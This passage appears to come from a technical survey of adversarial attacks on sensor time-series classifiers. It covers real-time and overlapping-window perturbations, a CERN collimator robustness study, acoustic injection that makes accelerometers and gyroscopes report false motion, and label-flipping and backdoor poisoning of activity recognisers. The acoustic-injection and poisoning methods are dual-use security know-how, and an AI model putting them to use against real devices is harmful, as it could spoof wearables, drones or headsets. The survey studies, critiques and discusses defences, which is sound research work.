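*Real-Time Adversarial Attacks* (Gong, Li and colleagues, 2019) describes the first constraint as a trade-off in which an attacker who waits longer sees more of the input but can alter less of it. The perturbation at time t can depend only on readings up to t − d − 1, where d is the delay in computing and emitting it.

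One attack on one-second voice commands adds five bursts of noise, each a hundredth of a second long, and varies only their timing. An optimiser with access to the whole recording searched for effective times, and a recurrent network learned to imitate its choices using only the audio received so far. With the loudest bursts, the optimiser changed the predicted label 90.5% of the time and the network 43.5%.

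Having to act before the recording ends probably explains only part of that gap. The network's bursts missed the times the optimiser chose by 0.114 seconds on average, but its predictions were still off by 0.109 seconds after it had received the full recording. Most of the timing error therefore came from the network imitating the optimiser imperfectly.

Deka, Stipanović and Tomlin (2020), in *Dynamically Computing Adversarial Perturbations for Recurrent Neural Networks*, attacked an activity-recognition model without using future readings. The model processes accelerometer and gyroscope data step by step and updates an internal state. At each step, the attack uses the current reading and that state to find a small change that moves the state away from its normal values. With changes of at most 0.15 per reading, it altered the label of 85% to 100% of the windows for five activities, but only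 21% for lying down. Targeted attacks changed "standing" to "sitting" every time and to "walking" 77% of the time.

This attacker needs full access to the model while it runs, and must change each reading the moment it arrives. The network resets its state at the start of every window. If windows overlap, two or more runs are in progress at once, and a change that helps the attack in one may not help in the others.

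### One reading in many windows

With windows of 128 readings and half overlap, each reading enters the model twice. Counting from zero, reading 100 is at position 100 in the first window and position 36 in the second. If the window advances one reading at a time, each reading enters the model 128 times, once at every position.

FGSM applied to each window separately might raise reading 100 in one window and lower it in the next. Software that compared the overlapping parts could detect the mismatch, as it could with mismatched copies in the images made from phone taps. An attacker at the sensor has to choose one value for each reading. Su, Bao and Zhang (2026), in *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting*, choose it by adding up the reading's derivatives over all the windows that contain it. The same step would keep the copies in a tap image equal.

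If those derivatives had equal sizes and random signs, a shared change would keep half its effect with two windows and about 7% with 128. The real loss should be much smaller, because neighbouring windows are nearly identical and many networks respond similarly to a pattern wherever it occurs.

Su and colleagues tested forecasting models on windows of 96 readings that advance one reading at a time, and allowed changes of up to 10% of each value. Their attack, which also uses momentum, raised the mean squared error by an average of 10.9% on transformer data, 25.7% on electricity consumption and 9.5% on road traffic. Attacks that treated windows separately and then picked one of the conflicting values at random raised the error by at most 6.4%, 8.4% and 3.1%. Random picking is a weak baseline because it breaks up the coordination between neighbouring readings. The method also uses the recorded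 future to compute its loss, so it meets the overlap constraint but not the first constraint.

### Aligning a crystal at the Large Hadron Collider

In *Adversarial Robustness of Time-Series Classification for Crystal Collimator Alignment*, Fink, Fernandez Adiego and colleagues (2026) studied overlapping windows in a classifier at CERN, the European particle physics laboratory. Crystal collimators are bent crystals that steer stray particles away from the collider's beam and into an absorber. This steering, called channeling, works only within a small range of angles. To find that range, operators rotate the crystal while two monitors record beam losses. When the crystal is aligned, losses near it usually fall and losses at the absorber peak.

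A convolutional network reads the two signals through a window that advances one reading at a time. It labels each window "no channeling", "channeling" or "partial well". The last label means that other planes in the crystal are trapping particles less effectively. A human expert uses the resulting probability curve to choose the region for fine alignment.

If the network reports channeling where there is none, the scan may stop at a poor angle. If it misses channeling, it overlooks the best angle, which leads to unnecessary new scans and wastes scarce beam time. The researchers are mainly concerned about noise from radiation and the sensors, and they use attacks to search for the worst noise that could plausibly occur.

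Both monitors respond to the same beam, so the perturbation has a shared part and a separate part for each channel c:

δ(t, c) = σ(c) · (0.10 · u(t) + 0.02 · v(t, c)),

where u and v lie between −1 and 1 and σ(c) is the channel's standard deviation. No reading can therefore change by more than 0.12 standard deviations. The researchers chose these limits as a cautious upper bound on the fluctuations they saw in normal data.

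The missed-channeling test used one recorded scan, with a single perturbation optimised over windows 190 to 205. Each reading had the same altered value in every window that contained it. The network's output in that region changed from "channeling" to "partial well", while the rest of the scan looked the same.

Fink and colleagues call this a proof of concept. It covers one scan, and their algorithm doesn't guarantee the longest possible run of errors or a smooth change in the probabilities. The 16 windows are almost the same input, so fooling all of them is less impressive than fooling 16 separate windows. If each held 300 readings, the first and last would share 285. The optimiser also had the whole recording, so the result doesn't show that someone could do this during a live scan.

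The perturbation also seemed to rescale the probability curves. If the channeling curve keeps its shape, an expert who looks for its peak might still find the right angle, even though the label is wrong.

Their wider tests used 296 separate windows, on which the network was 93.9% accurate. Under PGD with the same limits, its robust accuracy, the share of windows on which the attack failed, was 79.4% with one software library and 83.8% with another. These figures depend heavily on preprocessing. The system normalises each window and fills short ones with zeros, and a simple attack on the processed input can alter those zeros or produce values that no normalised signal could have. Robust accuracy under such an attack was 9.5%, but rose to 76.7% after the researchers checked the attack's examples against the real system.

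That is still lower than the 79.4% from their own method, and another simple variant gave 66.9%. Either the check accepted some changes that the limits forbid, or their method missed valid attacks and the network's robustness is below 79.4%.

Further training on adversarial examples raised robust accuracy from 79.4% to 86.2%, and from 39.2% to 57.8% when the attack budget was doubled. Accuracy on clean data rose slightly, to 94.3%. The researchers conclude that fully autonomous alignment is still difficult because some attacks succeed.

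### Producing a perturbation in one pass

An attacker working on a live stream has little time for repeated gradient steps. GENADA, the generator that Baronov and colleagues used against three kinds of network, does most of the computation in advance. A network G learns to turn a series x into a perturbation by minimising

L(f(x + ε · tanh(G(x))), ¬y),

where f is the target model, L is its classification loss and ¬y is the wrong one of two labels. The function tanh keeps every value between −1 and 1, so no reading changes by more than ε. During training, the target's weights stay fixed and only G changes. In the attack itself, the researchers replace tanh with the sign function, which moves every reading by the full ε.

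Training the basic version requires the target's gradients, but using it doesn't. A distilled version needs them only once, when the attacker runs iterative FGSM on the training series and stores the perturbations. The attacker then trains G to reproduce these by minimising the squared difference, with an optional penalty on perturbation size. This version keeps tanh in the attack because iterative FGSM moves some readings by less than ε, and the sign function couldn't reproduce those smaller changes.

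Baronov and colleagues found that some imperfect imitations of an attack beat the original against two targets on the Strawberry dataset, although they write that a perfect imitation can't do so.

The table shows the percentage of predictions that changed, averaged here over their nine combinations of dataset and target.

| Attack | Predictions changed |
|---|---|
| FGSM | 48% |
| Iterative FGSM, ten steps | 80% |
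| GENADA, one pass | 71% |
| GENADA, repeated passes | 74% |

One-pass GENADA beat iterative FGSM in three of the nine cases. These averages overstate the generators' performance, because the researchers report the best result among several generator designs for each case.

The two versions of GENADA were the fastest attacks tested, but the paper shows the times only in a scatter plot and gives no speed-up figure. If a backward pass takes twice as long as a forward pass, ten steps of iterative FGSM take roughly as long as 30 forward passes through the target, compared with one pass through a generator of similar size. Running the generator 15 times would reduce the advantage to about a factor of two.

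GENADA's generator, G, takes a whole series as input, so with windows of 2.56 seconds the attacker must wait 2.56 seconds before running it, however fast it is. By then, an attacker at the sensor can no longer change those readings. GENADA therefore suits an attacker who can alter a stored window before the model reads it. For a live stream, the generator would have to use past readings to predict what changes to make to future ones, as Gong and colleagues' network did.

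### A fixed perturbation and its timing

A universal perturbation avoids the problem because the attacker computes it in advance and adds it to whatever arrives, as in the ECG attack SCAR. *Universal Adversarial Perturbations for CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2019) did this with brain signals. One task was to tell from a person's EEG whether an image was the one they were looking for. A fixed perturbation that changed each scaled reading by at most 0.2 cut one network's accuracy from 81% to 17%, while random noise with the same limit left it at 80%.

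The network's average accuracy across the two classes was 50% because it gave almost every recording the same label, the rarer of the two. On a task with four classes, accuracy fell to about 25% for the same reason. An operator might soon notice a monitor stuck on one label.

Knowing when to start the attack is a separate problem. *Tiny noise, big mistakes*, a 2020 study of brain-controlled spelling systems, also used a fixed perturbation, which the attacker adds as soon as a recording begins. The review *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Physiological Computing* (2021) notes that this attack still needs the exact starting time to work best.

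A perturbation's effect can depend heavily on its timing. Suppose a linear model's weights rise and fall five times a second and the perturbation matches them. If it arrives 0.05 seconds late, it has no effect, and at 0.1 seconds late it has its full effect in the wrong direction. Averaged over every possible shift, a repeating perturbation with a mean of zero has no effect on a linear score. Convolutional networks are easier targets because the non-linear step after each filter can stop the responses at different positions from cancelling out.

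In *Universal Fourier Attack for Time Series*, Coda, Clymer and colleagues (2022) tested misaligned timing on speech and on voltage sensor recordings from 20 household devices. Their networks had to identify the spoken word or the device. The attack repeats one perturbation in a loop and, like Chen and colleagues' ECG attack, is trained with random time shifts.

| Data | Training | Success when aligned | Success when shifted |
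|---|---|---|---|
| Speech | Without shifts | 35% | Below 15% |
| Speech | With shifts | 30–37% | 30–37% |
| Voltage | With shifts | 70–73% | 70–73% |

Training with shifts therefore weakened the attacks on speech only slightly, even when the timing was right. The perturbations weren't small, though. They had a tenth of the signal's power, or about 32% of its typical amplitude.

The same training could solve the overlap problem. If the loop is as long as the window, every window contains one full cycle, and overlapping windows differ only in where the cycle starts. If windows overlap by half, an attacker who knows their boundaries could do even better with a loop of 64 readings, which would put the same perturbation at the same positions in every window. When the window advances one reading at a time, only a constant offset stays the same in every window, and normalising each window removes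 it.

Realism constraints can weaken a universal perturbation considerably. *Towards Trustworthy Wi-Fi CSI-based Sensing* (2025) tested such perturbations on systems that recognise activities from disturbances in Wi-Fi signals. The constraints cut the success rate from 59% to 30% on one benchmark and from 72% to 21% on another, at the same signal-to-perturbation ratio as in Coda and colleagues' test.

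Nobody seems to have published a test of misaligned timing on body-worn accelerometers. Researchers could run one on the continuous recordings in MHEALTH by adding a looped perturbation at random starting times, cutting the stream into windows afterwards, and counting how many windows in a row the model gets wrong.

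## Sound that makes an accelerometer report false motion

Most of the attacks described so far change readings after a sensor has produced them, so the attacker first needs access to an app, a connection or the model's input. Sound can make the sensor itself produce false readings. This is signal injection, like the false signals that Ono and colleagues fed into an ECG by wire, but it can work without touching the device. The false readings come from the device's own sensor, so a system that checks only where readings come from will accept them. Each false reading is also the same in every overlapping window, so there are no mismatched copies to detect.

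### How a chip measures acceleration

The accelerometer in a phone or watch is a microscopic mechanical structure on a chip. A small mass hangs on springs. When the device accelerates, the mass lags behind until the springs pull it along. The force needed to accelerate a mass m is m·a, and a spring with stiffness k that stretches by a distance d pulls with a force k·d. The two are equal when

d = m·a / k,

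so twice the acceleration moves the mass twice as far.

The chip measures this distance through the capacitance (the ability to store charge) between the mass and fixed plates beside it, which changes as the mass moves. A circuit turns the change into a voltage, an amplifier enlarges it, a low-pass filter removes fast variation, and a converter measures the result at regular intervals and outputs numbers. Digital accelerometers contain all of these parts, while analogue ones output a voltage that another chip converts.

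A mass on springs also has a resonant frequency, at which it vibrates most easily. Sound pushes on the mass through rapid changes in air pressure. At most frequencies the mass barely moves, but near resonance the pushes keep time with its motion and the vibration builds. The circuit measures only the mass's position, so it can't distinguish this vibration from real acceleration.

Trippel, Weisse and colleagues (2017), in *WALNUT*, modelled the measured signal as a simple sum:

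measured(t) = true(t) + A · cos(2πFt + φ),

where F is the frequency of the sound, φ is its phase and A depends on its loudness and on how close F is to resonance. They checked this by shaking an accelerometer 70 times a second while playing a tone at it. The output was the sum of the two vibrations.

### How a fast vibration becomes slow motion

Trippel and colleagues found two hardware weaknesses that let resonant vibration register as false motion. A good low-pass filter should otherwise remove this vibration, because it is far faster than any human movement.

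An accelerometer can report false motion when its filter passes part of the sound's vibration to a converter that samples too slowly to follow it. This causes aliasing, in which a fast wave looks like a slow one because the converter measures it only at scattered points. Suppose, for illustration, that a converter takes 100 readings a second and the tone is 1,001 Hz. The tone completes 10.01 cycles between readings, so each reading falls a hundredth of a cycle further along the wave than the last. Over 100 readings, this traces one smooth cycle, which the software receives as a movement that repeats once a second.

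| Invented tone | Cycles between readings | Motion in the data |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 Hz | 10 | Constant acceleration |
| 1,001 Hz | 10.01 | One cycle a second |
| 1,002 Hz | 10.02 | Two cycles a second |
| 1,050 Hz | 10.5 | 50 cycles a second |

Filtering after this point can't reliably remove the false motion. The 20 Hz filter that Anguita and colleagues applied to their phone recordings would remove only the signal in the last row, because the others look like tilting or walking and would pass through.

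The other weakness is an amplifier with too small a range. Suppose the vibration makes the voltage alternate between +4 and −4, but the amplifier can only output values from −2 to +3. It cuts off the peaks, so its output alternates between +3 and −2, and the average shifts from 0 to 0.5. The low-pass filter then removes the fast alternation but passes the average, which the software receives as a steady acceleration. A better filter can't prevent this, because the false signal is already steady when it reaches the filter.

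Trippel and colleagues call an attack through aliasing "output biasing" and one through clipping "output control". Output biasing depends on the converter's timing, which the attacker doesn't know exactly. In output control, the false value depends on the sound's loudness and not on the sampling rate.

### Twenty accelerometers, a step counter and a toy car

The researchers tested two copies of each of 20 accelerometer models from five manufacturers, with a speaker 10 cm above the sensor at about 110 decibels. They counted a model as affected if its readings shifted or fluctuated by at least 0.1 g. Fifteen models (75%) were vulnerable to biasing and 13 (65%) to control. Eleven were vulnerable to both, so 17 of the 20 were vulnerable to at least one. The two copies of each model behaved identically, so an attacker could prepare using a purchased copy of the same model.

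The three unaffected models were all automotive sensors from one manufacturer, whose other two models gave false readings of no more than 0.15 g. For other manufacturers' models, the largest false readings ranged from 0.6 g to 7.9 g. Most of the unaffected sensors were larger, which suggests that size affects vulnerability, although they could still resonate at tones outside the tested range.

These figures come from bare sensors very close to a loud speaker. A casing can weaken the effect. The same accelerometer model gave false readings of up to 2 g inside one Samsung phone and only 0.4 g inside another.

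To show how far they could shape the output, the researchers made several sensors spell "WALNUT" on a plot of acceleration. Biasing lasted only one or two seconds on digital accelerometers, whose converters sample at slightly irregular intervals. That is shorter than one 2.56-second window of activity data. Biasing lasted tens of seconds on analogue sensors with more precise converters, and control through clipping could continue indefinitely.

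Two demonstrations used finished products. In one, the team played a tone at a motionless Fitbit One for about 40 minutes, and the device counted 2,100 steps, enough to earn 21 points in a rewards programme. The team didn't need to shape the signal, because an ordinary fluctuation was enough to register as steps. In the other, a phone app steered a toy car according to the phone's tilt. A sound file playing through the phone's own speaker changed the accelerometer reading, which made the car drive forwards, stop and reverse. One app could therefore interfere with another's motion data by playing audio.

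Neither demonstration required fine control of the accelerometer's output or involved fooling a neural network. The Fitbit only had to receive a signal that resembled steps, and the car app reacted to three acceleration levels on one axis (about 0 g, 0.3 g and 1 g).

### Two ways to sample more safely

Trippel and colleagues proposed two software defences, both of which change when the converter takes its readings.

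Randomised sampling delays each reading by a random amount, up to one full cycle of the resonant vibration. The readings then fall at random points in the vibration, as often above zero as below, so a moving average cancels much of it. Real movement barely changes during such a short delay. If the vibration has an amplitude of 1 g, the average of 16 readings still has a typical error of 1/√32 g, or about 0.18 g. Averaging more readings reduces the error but also blurs quick movements.

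Out-of-phase sampling takes two readings half a vibration cycle apart and averages them. If the true acceleration is s and the sound adds +v to the first reading, it adds −v to the second:

½ · [(s + v) + (s − v)] = s.

For a hypothetical sensor that resonates at 1,000 Hz, the readings would be half a millisecond apart. A wrist moving back and forth twice a second with a peak of 1 g changes its acceleration by at most about 0.006 g in that time, so the defence hardly affects the measurement of real motion. However, the vibration cancels completely only if the tone matches the frequency the designer assumed, and many sensors resonate over a range of frequencies. If the tone is 10% higher, about 16% of the vibration remains.

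The researchers used sound to create a false square wave in the output of two analogue accelerometers, and both methods greatly reduced it. But neither method stops an attack through clipping, because the false acceleration is present whenever the converter takes a reading. Both also require control over the exact sampling times, which the researchers had because an external converter read their analogue sensors. Only four of the 17 affected models were vulnerable to biasing alone, and only two of those, the two in this test, were analogue.

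Preventing clipping requires hardware changes, such as an amplifier with a wider range or an extra filter before the amplifier. Both add cost, and a larger amplifier also takes more space and power. Stiffer springs would move the sensor's resonance further from the frequencies the filter must pass, but would make the sensor less sensitive. Foam around the chip protects against both kinds of attack, if the device has room for it.

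### Keeping control as the sampling rate drifts

Aliasing also magnifies small errors in the converter's clock. In the invented example, a 1,000 Hz tone completes exactly ten cycles between readings, so every reading is the same. If the sampling rate drifts from 100 to 100.1 readings a second, the tone is 1 Hz below ten times the sampling rate, and the readings form a wave that repeats once a second. The 0.1 Hz drift therefore shifts the frequency in the data by 1 Hz.

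In *Injected and Delivered*, Tu, Lin and colleagues (2018) proved that this amplification occurs in general and looked for ways to keep control despite it. Much of their work concerned gyroscopes, which also contain a vibrating mass. Devices add up a gyroscope's readings to calculate which way they are facing. If a false reading swings equally in both directions, the calculated heading therefore returns to where it started.

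Tu and colleagues leave the false reading swinging back and forth but make the swing uneven. One method plays the sound loudly while the false reading points the way the attacker wants and softly while it points the other way. The other method changes the pitch slightly so that the false reading turns back before it reaches the unwanted side. In theory, the average false rotation speed is at most 32% of the peak with the loudness method and about 64% with the basic pitch method. In two tests on motionless iPhones, they measured 15% and 58%. Over about 25 seconds, the calculated heading turned by 1,008 degrees on one phone and 372 degrees on the other.

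Sound affected 23 of the 25 devices tested, which included self-balancing scooters, robots, camera stabilisers and virtual reality equipment. The researchers could steer the behaviour of 17, had very limited control over two, and could only disrupt the other four. Attacks through gyroscopes gave more control than attacks through accelerometers, which many devices use mainly to find the direction of gravity.

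The attacker in these tests could watch a motor turn or an image move, infer the current false reading and adjust the sound by hand. A phone that verifies its owner's walk without showing the result gives no such continuous feedback. The methods also control only the direction and average size of the false motion, not each separate reading, though this is enough to turn a camera.

### A headset that loses its place

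Many devices combine motion sensors with cameras, which might reveal that the reported motion is false. In *Siren Song*, Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) tested this on headsets that must constantly estimate their own position to place virtual objects in the wearer's surroundings.

The first tests were simulations that added constant errors to recorded accelerometer data and left the camera images unchanged. With one open-source tracking program, an error of about 0.2 g on one axis put the final position 1.1 metres off. Errors above about 0.6 g made the program lose track and reset its position to the starting point. Another program didn't reset, and its estimated position drifted without limit. The same false motion can therefore have different effects depending on how the software recovers from errors.

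The researchers put a Microsoft HoloLens 2 on a remote-controlled car and played a tone from 5 to 10 cm away as it drove forward. The headset's tracked position jumped back to the start in more than 90% of trials. The attack failed below roughly half of the speaker's maximum volume. The jump also didn't occur when the headset was still, perhaps because the software then treated the vibration as noise. Standing still didn't fully protect users, since in another demonstration a virtual keyboard drifted out of a stationary user's view.

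A Meta Quest 3 showed no clear response to the same range of tones. Huang and colleagues suggest that this may be because of its casing or the position of its sensor.

The researchers consider fine control of the readings difficult in practice, because the sensor sits inside the headset and the attacker doesn't know when it samples. Their demonstrations relied instead on resets and irregular drift, which were enough to return a racing game's car to its starting point or keep a virtual wall in front of the user. They never achieved full control over the estimated position.

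### How matters stand

*SoK* ("systematisation of knowledge"), a broader review from August 2025 by Xiao, Zhu and colleagues, compares attacks on many kinds of sensor. The longest range it lists for sound attacks on motion sensors is 7.7 metres. The attacker must know the target's resonant frequency and usually needs an audio amplifier, which makes the equipment hard to carry or hide. Tu and colleagues estimated that an attacker can steer a device from only a half or a third of the distance at which sound first has a visible effect.

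Xiao and colleagues don't say which chips have improved since 2017, so the figures of 75% and 65% apply only to 20 models from that time. Buyers can't easily find out which of today's devices are at risk, because manufacturers mostly test accuracy with the signals a sensor should measure, and datasheets don't list its responses to others. But the problem hasn't disappeared. In *Banshee*, Li, Brewington and colleagues (2026) found exploitable resonances in the camera mounts of two commercial drones.

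Combining several sensors helps, since different models usually resonate at different frequencies and one tone is unlikely to affect them all. *SoK* (2025), another review, which covers autonomous vehicles, also concludes that combining sensors reduces the effect of attacks on deployed systems. But Xiao and colleagues describe an experiment in which false data from one sensor corrupted a tilt estimate calculated from an accelerometer, a gyroscope and a magnetometer, because the software relied most on the sensor under attack. They suggest building several masses with different resonances into one accelerometer, so that at least one keeps working.

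### Sound compared with a calculated perturbation

A gradient attack on a window of 384 readings sets a separate value for each reading on each axis. An attacker using a steady tone can vary only its frequency, loudness and phase, and can't set the phase reliably without knowing when the converter samples. The attacker also can't control the axes independently. Some accelerometers in Trippel and colleagues' test responded on only one axis, and when several axes respond to the same tone, changing its loudness affects them all.

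The linear model gives a rough estimate of how much weaker an attack is when it is limited to a wave. For one axis with 128 readings and weights of size 1 and random sign, a gradient attack with budget ε moves the score by 128ε. A wave of height ε typically moves it by about 11ε, even with perfect timing. If the attacker can also pick the best of the 63 frequencies that complete a whole number of cycles in the window, the wave moves the score by about 25ε, a fifth of the gradient attack's effect.

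The gap is much smaller for a model that detects a rhythm. If its weights rise and fall like a wave, a matching wave has 79% of the gradient attack's effect. Sound may therefore work better for attacks that imitate walking, as the Fitbit result suggests, than for attacks that need a jagged pattern.

A stronger false signal can also make up for sound's lack of precision. In the example with random signs, a wave of about 0.5 g would match a gradient attack limited to 0.1 g per reading. All but two of the affected accelerometer models in the 2017 test gave false readings at least that large. An attacker who only wants the wrong label might not need gradients, since a strong false vibration could be enough. But a vibration that size would probably stand out in the data, and if it resembles real steps, a classifier that labels it "walking" is correctly classifying the data it received.

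Targeted attacks are harder to deliver. An attacker whose sound reaches one sensor among several has the partial control that Kurniawan and colleagues studied, but their attack set each of that sensor's readings separately. A sound attack would also have to work despite clock drift, a moving wearer and a changing distance to the speaker. Ono and colleagues' attacks on heart signals were also much weaker when delivered physically.

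No published experiment seems to have used a network's gradients to design a sound and then played it at the inertial sensor of a device for activity recognition or motion biometrics. Attacks on other sensors show that the general approach can work. Xiao and colleagues describe research on cameras and laser scanners that optimises the physical signal and traces its effect through to the network's output. *Adversarial Perturbations of Physical Signals* (2024) does this for underwater sound by including the equations of wave motion in the calculation.

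Li and colleagues attacked a drone that follows a person with a camera on a motorised mount. The mount uses a gyroscope to keep the camera steady, so a false rotation reading makes it swing the camera. The attack runs a substitute for the drone's tracking software and uses gradient descent to choose how fast the camera should turn to make the tracker confuse the person with someone nearby. It then produces sound or vibration that causes roughly that rotation, and updates the plan four times a second.

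In 110 physical trials, the tracker switched to the wrong person 79.1% of the time, and it either switched or lost its target 95.5% of the time. Only ten of these trials took place in flight. They used a vibrating device attached to the camera mount and produced six switches and two losses. Another fifty trials used a loudspeaker that did not touch the drone, but the drone was on a platform. In simulation, the attack was substantially less successful without the gradient-based optimisation, so the optimisation added to the effect of vibration alone.

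But the tracker analyses video and never receives the gyroscope's readings. The attack uses gradients to choose a rotation speed every quarter of a second. In that time, an activity recogniser sampling at 50 Hz would take 12 or 13 readings per axis. Moving a camera in roughly the right direction is much easier than reproducing a calculated perturbation reading by reading.

A convincing test on a wearable would have to compare the calculated sound with an ordinary tone of the same loudness. If both changed the label equally often, the attack's success would be due to the vibration rather than the gradients.

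## Planted triggers and shared pretrained models

The attacks described so far change a model's inputs but not the model itself. An attacker can also corrupt the data the model learns from, which is known as data poisoning. The resulting errors become part of the model's weights and affect everyone who uses it. To do this, the attacker must be able to alter the training data before the model is finished.

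In activity recognition, attackers get such an opening when developers collect labelled recordings from the public. Developers can't easily check whether a stranger who labelled a home recording "standing" was really standing, whereas a laboratory can film its volunteers and check the labels against the video.

### Flipping labels

In label flipping, the attacker changes the labels but leaves the readings intact. In *Label Flipping Data Poisoning Attack Against Wearable Human Activity Recognition System* (2022), Shahid, Imteaj and colleagues tested this on Anguita and colleagues' phone recordings. They replaced between 1% and 30% of the training labels with randomly chosen wrong ones and trained four classifiers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

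| Classifier | No flips | 5% flipped | 15% flipped | 30% flipped | 30% flipped, then relabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | 94 | 77 | 39 | 19 | 89 |
| Decision tree | 86 | 65 | 35 | 18 | 82 |
| Random forest | 92 | 84 | 56 | 27 | 88 |
| XGBoost (boosted trees) | 96 | 83 | 55 | 27 | 88 |

These losses are much larger than random flips should cause. With 30% of the labels flipped, 70% of walking windows still have the label "walking", while each of the five wrong labels appears on about 6%. A classifier that learns the most common label for each movement should still be right most of the time. Instead, two of the four classifiers did little better than guessing, which would give about 17%. Flipped labels in the test data wouldn't explain this, because a perfect classifier would still score 70%. Shahid and colleagues don't discuss the discrepancy, so their figures are a poor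 guide to how many flipped labels a system can tolerate.

An attacker could do serious damage with far fewer flipped labels by targeting one rare activity. Shahid and colleagues give the example of a fall detector that learns to classify a fall caused by a heart attack as sitting. Suppose a dataset of 10,000 windows contains 100 correctly labelled falls. If an attacker adds 101 falls labelled "sitting", about 1% of the data, most falls in the dataset will have the wrong label.

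The repair in the last column of the table gives each contributed window the most common label among its nine nearest neighbours in a small trusted dataset. This worked well, but it discards the contributors' labels and keeps only their readings. *Adaptive and Robust Data Poisoning Detection and Sanitization in Wearable IoT Systems* (Mithsara, Yang and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a language model to reason step by step about whether the readings or the label look tampered with, and to suggest a correction.

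### How a network learns a hidden rule

A backdoor is more selective than label flipping. The attacker adds a trigger, such as a train of short pulses, to some of the training windows and labels those windows "sitting". During training, the network can reduce its loss by learning both the ordinary activities and the rule that the trigger means "sitting". It still classifies windows without the trigger normally, so a test on clean data may not detect the backdoor.

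The trigger can be faint, because the network can add up its effect over the whole window. Suppose it raises or lowers each of 384 readings by 0.05 in a fixed pattern. A filter with weights of +1 and −1 in the same pattern responds to the trigger with 384 × 0.05 = 19.2. If ordinary readings vary independently with a standard deviation of 0.2, the filter's response to them has a standard deviation of 0.2 × √384, or about 3.9. The trigger therefore shifts the filter's response by about five standard deviations, although it changes each reading by only a quarter of a standard deviation.

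FGSM exploits the same accumulation but finds a pattern the network already responds to, while a backdoor attacker chooses the pattern and has the network learn it.

A defender can expose a fixed trigger by averaging many poisoned windows, because the different movements tend to cancel and the trigger remains. An attacker can avoid this by using a generator network G to compute a separate trigger δ = G(x) for each window x. For example, the trigger might follow the wearer's steps, so its position changes from window to window. The trigger is then much harder to see in the average, and a defender who finds one trigger still doesn't know exactly what to look for in the next window.

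### A trigger generator that plants nothing

Chathoth and Lee (2025), in *Dynamic Black-box Backdoor Attacks on IoT Sensory Data*, built such a generator for activity recognition and gait authentication. They call the attack a backdoor, but they trained the classifiers on clean data and their attacker can't change the training data or the model, so the classifiers contain no hidden rule. By the usual definitions, this is an attack on a finished model. Much like GENADA, it uses a trained generator to produce the perturbations.

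The attacker in this study can change the readings before they reach a cloud service and can see the service's predictions. The generator takes a window, compresses it through three layers and expands it through three more to produce a perturbation δ. Training minimises

L(y_target, C(x + δ)) + λ · ‖δ‖²,

where C is the classifier and L is the loss for the label the attacker wants. The second term keeps the perturbation small, and λ sets how much that matters.

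Chathoth and Lee describe this as a black-box attack that needs only the classifier's output labels. But their algorithm trains the generator by backpropagation, and the first term of the loss depends on the generator only through the classifier. A label usually stays the same when the input changes slightly, so labels alone provide no useful gradient. The paper doesn't describe a substitute model or a way to estimate gradients from queries, so the experiments probably used the classifier's own gradients. That would make the training stage a white-box attack.

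They tested the attack on the phone recordings that Shahid and colleagues used, on another activity dataset called MotionSense, and on a gait dataset of 118 people. The gait network takes two recordings and predicts whether they come from the same person. The table compares the generator with random noise between −1 and 1.

| Dataset | Success with noise | Average change | Success with generator | Average change |
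|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gait | 7% | 0.50 | 91% | 0.22 |
| MotionSense | 20% | 0.50 | 98% | 0.08 |
| UCI phone recordings | 67% | 0.50 | 97% | 0.09 |

On the gait data, the attack succeeded 91% of the time when targeting one of the two answers and 90% when targeting the other. An attacker impersonating a phone's owner could therefore expect to succeed about 90% of the time, whichever answer means "same person".

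In these tests, however, the generator learned from 70% of the classifier's training data. When it learned from separate data, success on gait fell to 81% with the largest training set and 54% with the smallest. Success on the UCI recordings stayed between 96% and 98%, but the average change rose from 0.09 to between 0.56 and 0.74. These changes are larger than the random noise, which fooled the classifier 67% of the time on its own, though Chathoth and Lee describe them as minimal. The subtle version of the attack seems to depend on having the classifier's training data.

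The classifiers' clean accuracy was 94.3% on the UCI recordings and 95.66% on gait. These figures do not measure how well a backdoor can be hidden, because the attack never modified the classifiers.

The same problem affects two of the three defence tests, because both methods are meant to find traces of poisoned training and there were none here. Pruning sets some of a network's weights to zero to try to remove those that recognise a trigger. It left the attack's success at 98% and reduced clean accuracy by at most 1.4 points. Activation clustering looks for poisoned windows by checking whether the network's internal responses to a single label fall into two groups. It didn't separate the altered windows from the clean ones.

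Adversarial training is a fairer test. After being retrained on the generator's output, the gait classifier correctly classified 94.12% of the windows that generator altered. But when Chathoth and Lee trained a new generator against the retrained classifier, the new generator succeeded 87% of the time, so retraining had not made the classifier much harder to attack.

### Poison in synthetic training data

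*CLIP-guided Diffusion Model for Backdoor Generation in Sensor-based Human Activity Recognition* (Briston, Kosyk and Kuniyih, 2026) describes an attack that does interfere with training. Motion data from some groups, such as older adults, is scarce, so developers may fill the gaps with synthetic recordings. They can make these with a diffusion model, which learns to turn random noise into realistic data by removing the noise in many small steps.

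In this system, a text description guides these steps. A second model, based on OpenAI's image-and-text model CLIP, scores how well the partly finished signal matches the description, and the gradient of this score steers the next step. The activity classifier similarly picks the activity whose description best matches the signal.

The attacker controls some of the diffusion model's training data and can alter the text that guides the model. In the paper's example, the attacker takes a recording of walking and changes its description to "An old man is running". The diffusion model produces altered signals from such pairs, and these signals make up 10% of the samples in the backdoor training. To attack the finished classifier, the attacker passes a new recording through the same diffusion model. The trigger is the change the diffusion model makes to the signal, so it varies with each input.

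Using ten examples of each activity, the researchers measured how much the backdoor reduced the classifier's F1 score on clean data.

| Dataset | People | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skoda (car assembly work) | 1 | 0.986 | 0.961 |
| Opportunity (daily activities) | 4 | 0.933 | 0.873 |
| Hand gestures | 2 | 0.949 | 0.901 |

A loss of five or six points might alert a developer who had a clean model for comparison, but developers who turned to synthetic data because real recordings were scarce may not have such a model.

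Briston and colleagues report success rates of over 80%. On Skoda, the average rose from 60% with five examples of each activity to 90% with 20. They used an injection rate of 10% throughout, so the results don't show whether a smaller share would be enough.

The experiment also lacks a control to show how much of the success comes from the backdoor. The diffusion model rewrites the signal under the guidance of a text about a different activity, so the result may really look like that activity, and a classifier with no backdoor might give the same answer. The paper reports no test of the altered recordings on a cleanly trained classifier and doesn't measure how much the recordings changed.

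### One encoder in many products

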